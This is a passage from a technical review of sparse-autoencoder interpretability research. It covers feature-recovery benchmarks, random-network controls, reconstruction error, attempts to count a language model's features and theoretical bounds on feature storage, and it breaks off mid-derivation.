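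These recovery rates are much lower than those on Tang and colleagues' benchmark, partly because the features are more crowded, with 32 per dimension instead of 1.3. When a linear readout estimates one feature, interference from the others is typically about 0.45 times the value of an active feature, compared with roughly 0.1 on Tang and colleagues' benchmark. Nobody knows which level of crowding is closer to a language model's. Both benchmarks use features that turn on independently, whereas real features are often correlated.

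Shi and colleagues describe a more realistic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and the dictionaries have 4,096 latents. The features are correlated and hierarchical, and their frequencies vary widely. There too, a low reconstruction error can accompany poor feature recovery. Encoders that choose latents by matching pursuit, a more flexible search, reconstruct the data well but match the features poorly. They improve the reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between feature directions.

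### Directions that stay near their random start

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different test for Gemma 2 2B. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on layer 12 while preventing parts of the autoencoder from learning. If a measure depends on learned directions, these restricted dictionaries should score much worse on it than fully trained ones.

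In the mildest restriction, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The results were close to those of fully trained dictionaries:

| Measure | Fully trained | Kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting from a description whether a latent fires | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
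| Score for changing one fact and leaving others intact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Stricter controls did worse on some measures. When the decoder directions were frozen, the variance explained dropped to 0.58 and the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62. Freezing the encoder instead gave 0.60 for variance explained and 0.63 for editing. But concept detection hardly changed, and in one setting a frozen decoder matched the trained dictionary's accuracy of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

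The restricted dictionaries still learned a good deal. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, so a latent that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder and the firing thresholds could also adapt freely. The near-equal scores are good evidence that a dictionary can do well on these measures without accurate directions, but not that the restricted dictionaries learned nothing.

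Some measures do separate the dictionaries. Shi and colleagues point out that the gap in concept detection widens to between 3 and 8 per cent of the trained score when the test uses five latents instead of one. They also describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues had GPT‑2 small identify which of two people receives something, and tried to change its answer by editing only a few latents. A dictionary with a frozen random decoder did much worse at this than trained ones.

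The editing result in the table also depends on the layer. At a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama 3 8B, trained and restricted dictionaries both score near 0.5, so the test provides little information about either. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

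Another control randomises the language model and trains the autoencoder normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another they used the models before any training. They then trained TopK dictionaries on both the trained and the random models, with 64 latents per dimension, or 262,144 for the largest model.

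A second language model described each sampled latent, then used the description to judge whether the latent fired on marked tokens. Its scores on this task were similar for trained and random models, as were the broad patterns in explained variance. As a negative control, the team fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so the same word never had a consistent representation. Explained variance was often far lower in this control, and the judgments were little better than chance.

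Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. Text may already have a sparse structure that a random network preserves, or the random network may add sparse structure. Their small experiments support both. Multiplying a sum of feature directions by a random matrix gives another sum of the same kind, with new directions. When they passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, the output was easier to represent sparsely than the input.

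A random network still passes on information about its input, so the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on it can identify real properties of the text, as they did in Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model. A low reconstruction error and a good description of a latent are therefore weak evidence that the latent is part of a computation the model learned.

Trained and random models do differ in how many distinct tokens activate a latent. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread across the vocabulary. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract properties. In random models, it stayed low, and latents tended to fire on one token or a few. Gerasimov and colleagues' runs on GPT‑2 showed that the two kinds of model also differ in agreement between seeds.

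The clearest difference appears in board games, where researchers know what a model should represent. Karvonen and colleagues, as described by Shi and colleagues, studied models trained on written records of chess games. Coverage measures how well single latents identify facts about the board, such as which piece is on a square. Board reconstruction measures how well the most precise latents recover the whole position.

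| | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries for the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Dictionaries for a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The dictionaries captured information that the chess model had learned, but they missed much of what labelled probes could recover from the same activations. Such tests also need care, because pieces on their starting squares can inflate the score. At an early layer, where probes found little information about the board, board reconstruction still reached 0.52 for this reason, and it fell to 0.01 when the researchers left those squares out.

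Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries with 8,192 latents did better on these board tests than dictionaries with 4,096, even though both sizes scored about the same on the usual measures that don't use labels. An improvement, like a failure, can therefore leave reconstruction error almost unchanged.

### What the remaining error contains

The fitted scaling laws suggest that some error will remain however large a dictionary becomes. Researchers often call the unexplained part of the activations "dark matter". Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied it in public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

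For each dictionary, one study fitted the linear map that best predicts the error vector from the original activation. The idea is that a feature without a latent still has a direction in the activation, so a linear readout can estimate its value and should partly predict the error from leaving it out. Errors that the encoder introduces, for example by activating the wrong latents, need not be linear in the activation.

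The linear map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary, and explained less in dictionaries with more latents or more active latents. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70 to 95 per cent of its variation explained. Shi and colleagues caution that the first range is an average over the coordinates of the error vector, so it isn't exactly the predictable share of the total error.

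For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active, the team fitted the total fraction of variance unexplained as

0.186 + 2.708 M^(−0.317)

The part that the linear map could not predict stayed near 0.122 at every dictionary size. The rest of the error therefore falls into a part that shrinks as M grows and a predictable part that remains. Putting numbers into the two fits gives:

| Dictionary size M | Total unexplained | Shrinks with M | Predictable but remains | Not predictable |
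|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| No limit (extrapolated) | 0.186 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 |

The unpredictable part's share of the error rises from 39 to 56 per cent between the first two rows because the rest shrinks. Engels and colleagues interpret the shrinking part as features that the dictionary has not yet learned. They suggest that the remaining predictable part may come from dense structure, which a sparse dictionary can't capture efficiently. At several other layers, the unpredictable part fell somewhat as the dictionaries grew, rather than staying constant.

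The researchers ran several tests to see whether the two kinds of error differ. New autoencoders trained on the unpredictable part left 59 per cent of its variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the predictable part. Descriptions of the new latents were about 5 percentage points less accurate for the unpredictable part. When they kept a dictionary's directions but used a better method to choose the active latents, total error fell by 3 to 5 per cent, while the unpredictable part barely changed.

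These differences fit the view that the unpredictable part contains fewer missing features, but they are small. The split can also misclassify error from a missing feature. If two rare features share one dimension, as in h = f₁ − f₂, and only f₁ has a latent, a linear map can predict only about half of the error that f₂ leaves. The other half would count as unpredictable, even though one more latent could remove it. An estimate of missing features based only on the predictable part could therefore be too low.

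Adding latents reduces the error, but larger dictionaries tended to have relatively high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues found that a small dictionary's error on each token predicted a larger dictionary's error well.

### What the error does in circuits

If the error were only noise, removing it wouldn't hurt the model's performance. Researchers can test this when they trace a circuit, which is a graph of how latents affect one another and the model's output. Latents alone don't reproduce the model exactly, so the graph also has error nodes, each containing the difference between an activation and its reconstruction.

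Marks and colleagues traced circuits for tasks such as subject-verb agreement. They estimated how important each node was by the effect of replacing its value with the one from a contrasting prompt, such as a prompt with a plural subject instead of a singular one. Some error nodes were important by this measure, which suggests that they carry information about the specific prompt. Shi and colleagues report that removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the circuits.

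Error also accounts for much of the influence in larger graphs. Shi and colleagues describe work by Ameisen and colleagues on an 18-layer model, using transcoders with 10 million latents in total. Transcoders predict what a part of the network computes instead of rebuilding its activations. Ameisen and colleagues traced the paths from input to output and weighted each by its strength. Paths that avoided every error node carried 37 per cent of the weighted influence when each layer had a separate transcoder, and 61 per cent when the transcoders could write to several later layers.

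Part of that improvement may come from shorter paths. Their average length fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3, so each path had fewer chances to pass through an error node. In a related study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A large effect from removing the error does not by itself prove that the error contains a missing feature. The reconstruction may differ from any activation the model normally produces, and later layers may respond badly to it. Engels and colleagues review earlier work on this question. Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing activations with reconstructions harmed predictions more than random changes of the same size. Two later studies found that this gap disappeared when the comparison used changes in the direction between two real activations instead of a random direction.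 The model is more sensitive to changes in such directions, so the extra harm isn't peculiar to sparse autoencoders.

Engels and colleagues also added each part of the error back to the reconstruction while Gemma 2 9B was running. Each part restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. The unpredictable part therefore affects the model's predictions, even if it contains few missing features. Latents from the preceding parts of the network could predict at most about 10 per cent of the total error.

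### Variance is not the same as use

Squared error weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. Suppose the activations vary independently in several directions, with variance sⱼ along direction j, and the rest of the network multiplies a change in that direction by a gain gⱼ. Leaving out direction j adds sⱼ to the reconstruction error but gⱼ²sⱼ to the error in the output.

For example, suppose one direction has a variance of 99 and a gain of 0.01, and another has a variance of 1 and a gain of 1. A dictionary that captures only the first direction explains 99 per cent of the activation variance but loses 99 per cent of the variance in the output.

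*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) tested how this weighting affects the features an autoencoder learns. The readout is the final matrix that turns a network's activations into scores for possible outputs. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an activation error along the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the scores as an equal error along the second. The scaling is reversible, so it loses no information.

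In their main artificial test, they combined known features in the unscaled space and then applied a readout with unequal gains. They matched learned directions one-to-one with the true ones and averaged the cosine similarities. Autoencoders trained on the unscaled data scored 0.913 throughout. Those trained on the scaled data did worse as the gains became more unequal:

| Largest gain divided by smallest | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
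|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from scaled data | 0.913 | 0.855 | 0.744 | 0.633 | 0.506 |

Removing the scaling can also make recovery worse. In a related test with eight dimensions, sixteen features and a gain ratio of 100, the researchers instead combined the features in the scaled space. Training on the scaled data gave a recovery of 0.836, and undoing the scaling reduced it to 0.482. Recovery was best when training used the space in which the features had been combined, but nobody knows which space that is for a real network.

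Changing only the error measure did not solve the problem either. In another run at a ratio of 100, ordinary training on scaled data gave a recovery of 0.484. Correcting the weights in the loss raised it to 0.628, and removing the scaling from both the loss and the encoder's input raised it to 0.818. The scaling affects both how the encoder learns and which errors count most.

Xiao and Wilson then compared the two kinds of training on three small language models, using three sets of text and two sparsity levels. Training without the scaling reconstructed the unscaled activations better in all 18 combinations, while training with it reconstructed the output scores better in 17. Which dictionary has the lower error therefore depends on where one measures it, even when both versions of the data contain the same information.

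Experiments on trained networks also show that a part of a representation with little of the variance can have a large effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who looked for the part of a concept's representation that most directly affects which words the model produces. This part typically contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping it for the matching part of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the rest of the representation was swapped instead. A dictionary could miss the low-variance part with little effect on its error, although the experiment did not test whether dictionaries do.

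The choice of loss can also change how many latents a dictionary uses for a single direction. In another study that Shi and colleagues describe, Braun and colleagues examined the direction with the most variance at one point in a network. Changing the activation along this direction had no effect on the output except at the first token. A dictionary trained to reconstruct the activations used 593 latents for this direction, while one trained to preserve the network's output used two.

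A low reconstruction error is good evidence that a dictionary can rebuild activations like those in the test. If the model also predicts text almost as well when the reconstructions replace its original activations, the dictionary preserves most of the behaviour tested. Neither result shows which features the network has or how many there are.

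## Attempts to count features directly

The experimenter chooses a dictionary's size, but comparing dictionaries of different sizes might still reveal the number of features if some result stops changing, or peaks, at a particular size. A single dictionary also provides evidence beyond its size, because its latents differ in how often and how strongly they fire. Several groups have tried to estimate the number of features from this evidence. Since October 2026, others have argued that the network's own neurons are better units than learned latents, which suggests counting neurons instead.

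### Looking for the size at which dictionaries agree

*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture, proposed ways to find the right dictionary size without knowing the features. The researchers first tested these methods on artificial data whose features they knew. They used 512 random directions in 256 dimensions as the features, turned on about five per example, and gave each active feature a random strength between 0 and 1. They trained ReLU autoencoders on this data over a grid of dictionary sizes and L1 penalties.

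To compare two sets of directions, A and B, they used the mean max cosine similarity. For each direction in A, they found the most similar direction in B, and then averaged the results:

MMCS(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σ max cos(a, b), summed over every a in A, with the maximum over every b in B

This measures how well a dictionary recovers the features when A is the true features and B is the latents. Recovery was nearly complete for dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as there were features, provided the penalty was within a suitable range. Recovery is therefore a poor way to tell the right dictionary size from one several times too large.

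Nobody can calculate recovery for a language model, so the researchers also compared dictionaries with each other, using the smaller one as A and a larger one as B. If there are 512 features, a dictionary with 512 latents learns them all, and so does a larger one, so their similarity is close to 1. A dictionary with 1,024 latents also learns all 512, but its other latents die and keep roughly random directions. In 256 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 2,048 others has a similarity of only about 0.2, so comparing this dictionary with one twice its size would give an average of about 0.6. A dictionary with too few latents learns mixtures of features, which have no close match in a larger dictionary. Agreement should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary has exactly as many latents as there are features.

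On the artificial data, agreement did peak there. Dead latents gave a similar estimate, since they almost never appeared until the dictionary had more latents than there were features. Both parts of the loss also stayed nearly constant over a range of penalties, and recovery was good in that range.

The argument depends on narrow dictionaries mixing features. If a dictionary of 256 latents instead learned the 256 most common features separately, each would have an exact match in a larger dictionary, and agreement would already be close to 1. The argument also assumes that a wider dictionary leaves the features intact. Conjecture's features turned on independently, so the data had no hierarchy that could cause absorption.

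The researchers then applied the same tests to a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, using the activations of the 1,024 neurons in each layer. The similarity between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4. The results showed a faint ridge of higher agreement, but it may have continued beyond the largest dictionary, which had 102,400 latents. No latents were dead even at that size. The loss dropped sharply at around 1,024 latents but showed no clear optimum.

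The researchers called the lack of dead latents "very weak, tentative evidence" that the model had more than 100,000 features. They compared this with the residual stream's width of 256, which gives over 400 features per dimension. It also gives about 100 features for each of the 1,024 neurons whose activations they had used. Neither ratio is reliable, because the share of dead latents also depends on how the autoencoder was trained.

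In a later review of the post, its author strongly suspected that the dictionaries were undertrained and regretted giving a specific number, because many people had read too much into it. The author also regretted dividing the L1 penalty by the number of latents, which weakened the penalty in wider dictionaries and made splitting more likely. Paulo and Belrose's later comparisons across seeds don't suggest a peak either, since agreement fell as the dictionaries got wider.

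### Weighting latents by their activity

It's easier to estimate how many features are active on one input than how many there are in total. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) found that counting non-zero latents gives too high a number on artificial data. Dividing the sum of the latents' values by the largest value worked better. If three latents have a value of 1 and a fourth has 0.1, for example, the result is 3.1 instead of 4. The estimate closely matched the true number of active features up to about 20, then levelled off.

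The estimates hardly changed when the researchers varied the dictionary size or the number of features in the data. This makes the method useful for estimating the sparsity level k, but it gives almost no information about F. The method may become unreliable when there are far more features than dimensions, because the activations then start to look like random noise.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also weight latents by their activity, but over the whole dictionary. They add up each latent's values across many inputs and divide by the total for all latents. This gives latent i a share pᵢ, and the shares add up to 1. The effective number of features is then

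exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), summed over all latents

The expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy of the shares. It is highest when all the latents have equal shares. With four latents, the calculation gives:

| Shares of the four latents | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.59 | 1.8 |

The effective number is a clear improvement on the dictionary size because dead latents have a share of zero and don't affect it, and rare latents add little. However, it can still rise when a latent splits. If the latent with a share of 0.85 becomes two latents with 0.425 each, the effective number rises from 1.8 to 3.2, even if the network has no new feature.

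Bereska and colleagues interpret the effective number as the fewest neurons that could carry the features without interference. That interpretation fails for linear readouts of features that can occur in any combination. Four such features need four directions at right angles, even if three are rarely on. The effective number is better understood as a measure of how evenly activity is spread across the features.

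The effective number can also be much lower than the number of features. In the earlier example of a billion features whose frequencies follow Zipf's law and that are equally strong when active, it would be about 500,000.

To test the measure, the team trained 100 toy models like those Elhage and colleagues had used. Each compressed 20 features into five neurons, and the models differed in how sparse the features were. The researchers computed a reference value from each model's weights, then trained an autoencoder with 40 latents on its activations and calculated the effective number from the latents' activity. The effective numbers correlated with the reference values at r = 0.94.

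A simpler method, the sum of squared weights, works well on the toy models themselves but failed on the autoencoders, where it gave 0.1 to 0.7 features per neuron instead of the expected 1 to 4. The correlation shows that the entropy measure ranks toy models well by superposition, but not that its absolute values are right, since a measure that always gave twice the correct number would have a perfect correlation.

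Next, the team checked whether the effective number stops rising as the dictionary grows. They trained a network with 64 neurons on three parity tasks, in each of which it had to determine whether an odd number of four particular bits were on. They then trained dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents with different L1 penalties. The effective number levelled off at penalty weights of 0.1 or more, but at 0.01 it was still growing at the largest dictionary size. A weight of 10 suppressed the features entirely.

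The plateau is the best evidence so far that a dictionary can yield a count that doesn't just follow its size. Bereska and colleagues attribute the growth under the weak penalty to splitting, which is plausible because three small tasks limit how many meaningful features the network could need. Nobody knows that limit for a language model. A researcher who saw a plateau under one penalty and steady growth under another would need an independent reason to trust the plateau, since a strong penalty can also prevent weak or rare features from getting latents.

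The team accepts that changing the autoencoder's settings shifts all the counts, so it considers comparisons valid only between networks analysed with identical settings. In one such comparison, the effective number of a network learning modular addition dropped sharply when the network began to solve unseen problems. Training with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, lowered the effective number by up to half in the networks trained on parity.

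Small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences come closest to giving an absolute count. Bereska and colleagues measured an effective number of 12 features for reversal and 10 for sorting, whether the networks were compiled from a readable program or trained from scratch. When they compressed the networks into fewer dimensions than this, performance declined and then collapsed. They suggest that the absolute numbers may be meaningful in such restricted tasks.

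The results for a language model are harder to interpret. In one layer of Pythia 70M, 21,000 latents fired, and the team reports both an effective number of 5,600 and a peak of 10,000. Both numbers depend on a dictionary that someone else had trained, with a size and sparsity penalty chosen in advance.

### Charging a dictionary for its size

Another approach is to count the bits needed to describe the activations, including those for the dictionary. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde and colleagues (2024) imagine sending a network's activations to a friend, who has to rebuild them to within a tolerance ε. The description length is the total number of bits needed to send the latents' values for each input and the decoder that turns them back into activations. The preferred autoencoder has the shortest description length among those that meet the tolerance, which can apply either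 to the reconstruction error or to the effect on the model's predictions.

A wider dictionary has a larger decoder, and specifying one of its latents takes more bits. It therefore has to save bits elsewhere, for instance by using fewer active latents per input.

Choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description can discourage composition, in which a combination of features gets its own latent. An L1 penalty encourages composition. In the earlier example of objects with ten possible colours and ten possible shapes, a dictionary can have 20 latents, one for each colour and shape, or 100, one for each combination. If the sender knows that every object has one colour and one shape, naming an object takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, with either dictionary. The 20-latent dictionary has a smaller decoder, so it gives the shorter total description.

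However, the result depends on the code. If the sender knows only that two of the 20 latents are active, there are 190 possible pairs, and specifying one takes about 7.6 bits. The dictionary of combinations then saves almost a bit per object, which outweighs its larger decoder when there are enough objects.

The same problem arises with language models. Gao and colleagues' scaling law for GPT‑4 predicts nearly the same error for a dictionary of 16,384 latents with 128 active and a dictionary of 131,072 latents with 32 active. Suppose the layer has a width of 10,000, and the sender uses 8 bits for each latent value and each number in the decoder. The costs are then:

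| | M = 16,384, k = 128 | M = 131,072, k = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance unexplained | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Bits per token to name the active latents | 1,075 | 426 |
| Bits per token for their values | 1,024 | 256 |
| Bits for the decoder, sent once | 1.3 billion | 10.5 billion |

The wide dictionary saves about 1,400 bits per token but requires an extra 9.2 billion bits at the start. It therefore gives a shorter description than the narrow dictionary only for texts longer than about 6.5 million tokens. But the number of features in the model doesn't depend on how much text someone wants to describe.

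Unlike reconstruction error alone, description length gives a reason to stop widening a dictionary. It can select the best dictionary for a given code, error tolerance and amount of data, but changing any of these could change the selected size. For example, a stricter tolerance can justify more latents.

### Counting the network's own neurons

The network's own neurons could provide a feature count if each had one clear function. Unlike dictionary features, they do not depend on a second training process that can split or merge them. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, called poles. About 90 per cent of poles had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and the remaining 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood.

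These percentages depend on how weak an activation must be for a researcher to ignore it, and on what the researcher counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself" during training. A researcher could count this as one job that spread to related inputs or as several jobs. Cammarata doesn't think settling on a single score matters much.

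In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judge neurons by what they add to the model's output as well as by what makes them fire. A neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its output, the neuron appears to have a single job, even though the texts that activate it are unrelated. This helps explain how neurons can respond to unrelated texts yet rarely add two unrelated concepts at once.

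They also tested neurons by switching them off and by moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons in different layers could write the same concept, and a total count would then include that concept more than once. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of these neurons represented related concepts. So a fact doesn't generally correspond to one neuron, even when each neuron involved is easy to interpret.

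If most neurons do have one job, the number of basic units could be much smaller than some estimates of the number of concepts. Based on the figures in inneratom-ai's reply, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.7 million poles, across all its layers. OpenAI suggested that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of latents. Both estimates could be roughly right, because 1.3 million neurons can form nearly 900 billion pairs. The number of features depends on whether a combination of neurons counts as a separate feature.

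People choose the number of neurons before training, as they do dictionary size. Cammarata trained versions of the image model InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes. A smaller network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific kinds. Latents split in a similar way when a dictionary is made wider. But the network computes with its neurons, so a finer set of neurons changes the network itself and not just how someone describes it.

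Another possible count is the number of neurons a model needs on each token. Tigges and colleagues studied a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. They kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the prediction loss by 2.9 per cent. However, they left all the neurons on in another expert, which is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert in the count, the share of active neurons kept rose from about 8 to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12 per cent.

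Across the Gemma 3 models, inneratom-ai found that the number of neurons needed per token rose twentyfold, from about 14,000 to 286,000, with the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss allowed. In Qwen3, the number rose from 31,000 to 187,000. These numbers are closer to a sparsity level than to a total number of features, since different tokens can need different neurons.

Explaining one behaviour can take far fewer neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and that a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough for one task. This is consistent with needing hundreds of thousands of neurons per token, because a circuit for one task can leave out neurons that affect only other predictions.

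All these counts leave out part of the network. Neurons write to the residual stream, but so does attention, which moves information between tokens. Some neurons may also have functions that researchers haven't seen yet. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability is supposed to help anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations, so the choice of text for judging neurons matters. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes, which a small sample of text could easily miss.

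Some researchers also doubt the broader conclusion. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings is understood. The figure could be this low even if a high share of neurons have one main function, because knowing what a neuron responds to doesn't explain how the network combines it with the others.

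## How many features a layer can store and give back

Even if we can't count a model's features, the width d of a layer may limit how many that layer can hold. The limit depends on what we require of the features. The weakest requirement is that their directions overlap only slightly. A stronger one is that some decoder can recover the values of the active features. The strongest is that a single linear map can recover them, which matters because a neuron in the next layer starts from a weighted sum of activations.

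### Packing in nearly perpendicular directions

Suppose that all feature directions have length one and that no two may overlap by more than μ, in absolute value. If μ is zero, only d directions fit. For larger μ, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a standard argument that uses random directions. Each direction has d random entries, +1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap of two such directions is a sum of d small random terms that mostly cancel, and the chance that it exceeds μ is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are about F²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps too much is at most F² exp(−dμ²/2). As long as this is below one, some set of F directions must work, which allows

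F = exp(dμ²/4)

The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a layer grows exponentially with the layer's width, d. About ten billion fit in Gemma 2 2B, where d = 2,304, if every pair must be within 12 degrees of a right angle (a cosine similarity between -μ and μ, with μ = 0.2). Doubling the width squares that number.

Adding directions also crowds the space only slightly. With 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, a direction overlaps with its closest neighbour by about 0.15. With ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions, that overlap is about 0.08.

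But small overlaps between pairs don't guarantee that a decoder can recover several active features. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, each 120 degrees from the other two. They are spread as evenly as possible, but they add up to zero. When all three features are on with equal values, the activation is the same as when all three are off, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

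### Recovery by sparse optimisation

A decoder that knows the directions can search for the simplest explanation of an activation. One method, basis pursuit, considers every set of feature values that would produce the activation exactly and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Results from 2006, which Garg and colleagues restate, show that with suitable directions this recovers every combination of up to k active features exactly, at a width of about

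d = C k log(F/k)

where C is a constant. Directions are suitable if small groups of them never come close to cancelling, which rules out the triangle. Random directions usually qualify.

Counting the possible combinations helps explain the formula. There are roughly (F/k)^k ways to choose k active features out of F, so identifying one combination takes about k log₂(F/k) bits. Each coordinate of the activation supplies a limited number of bits at finite precision. With 50 active features, identifying the combination takes about 710 bits if F is a million and 1,210 if F is a billion, an increase of only about 70 per cent for a thousand times as many features.

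This result does not automatically apply to a sparse autoencoder, because the autoencoder has to learn the directions and its encoder does not search. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, argues that standard autoencoders therefore face the limits of linear decoding. Transformers can in principle search iteratively, so a language model might store features more densely than a standard autoencoder can read, but this argument does not show that any particular model does.

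### Recovery by one linear map

Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear map to read every feature to within an error ε. The map has to work for every combination of up to k active features with values between −1 and 1. Up to constants that depend on ε, the required width lies between

(k²/log k) log(F/k) and k² log F

The upper limit follows from the packing argument. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features can add at most ε to any readout. Setting μ = ε/k in the packing formula gives d = 4k² ln F / ε².

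The lower limit on d must hold for every arrangement, including those whose readout weights differ from the feature directions. Garg and colleagues consider a table with F rows and F columns that lists how much each feature adds to the reading of each other feature. Because every reading is computed from the layer's d numbers, the table has rank at most d. Alon proved a theorem that a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. By applying this theorem to many subsets of the features, Garg and colleagues show that if d is too small, there is a feature whose reading is changed by more than ε/k, in absolute value, by each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these changes have the same sign, so turning on those k features produces an error above ε.

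Adding an offset and a ReLU to each readout doesn't remove the nearly quadratic requirement. A ReLU never reverses the order of two scores, so it can separate "on" from "off" only if a cutoff on the weighted sum already could. In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, the ReLU greatly improved the estimates, but a cutoff of ½ on h already identifies f₁ when only one feature is on.

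This bound covers even the unluckiest combinations, in which all the interference has the same sign. Random directions typically overlap by about 1/√d, with either sign. If k overlaps all have the same sign, they add up to k/√d, but with random signs the total is typically only √(k/d). Keeping the first total small requires a width proportional to k², while the second needs a width proportional to k. Vompa proves a bound of the second kind. For any fixed set of k active features and randomly chosen directions, all F readouts are within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if there is no other noise and

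d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2F/δ)

For a layer of width 2,304 with a million features and an allowed error of ½, the packing construction guarantees that any three active features can be read back. Vompa's formula allows 15 active features, with a 1 per cent chance of failure. One public dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has about 38 latents active per token. If 38 of the million features were active, each with a value of one, and their directions were random, about 100 of the million readouts would be off by more than ½. Vompa's guarantee is an average over random directions, so it may not hold for the directions in a trained network.

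| Demand | Sufficient width, without constants | Effect of doubling k |
|---|---|---|
| No two directions overlap by more than μ | (log F)/μ² | none |
| Sparse optimisation recovers every combination | k log(F/k) | slightly less than double |
| One linear map reads a typical combination | k log F | double |
| One linear map reads every combination | k² log F | four times |

In every row, F appears only inside a logarithm, so if k is fixed, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width, even under the strictest requirement. Width limits how many features can be active at once much more tightly than how many can exist. Computing new features is harder than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of problems, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features.

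A feature's direction can also differ from the weights that read it. Those weights need to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but the directions don't have to be perpendicular to each other. Garg and colleagues construct an example by adding the same long vector to every feature direction, which makes the directions almost parallel. Weights perpendicular to the shared vector can still read each feature. A high cosine similarity between two directions therefore doesn't always mean that their features are hard to separate. However, if all the directions and readout weights have a length near one, the directions of different features must be nearly perpendicular.

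### The floor on linear readout

Every linear readout also has a minimum amount of interference, however well the network arranges its features. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, derive this minimum as follows. Let pᵢⱼ be the amount that feature j, with a value of one, adds to the reading of feature i. They scale each readout so that every feature adds its full value to its own reading (pᵢᵢ = 1). Without this step, shrinking all the readouts could make the interference look arbitrarily small.

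The numbers pᵢⱼ form a matrix of rank at most d. For any such matrix, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

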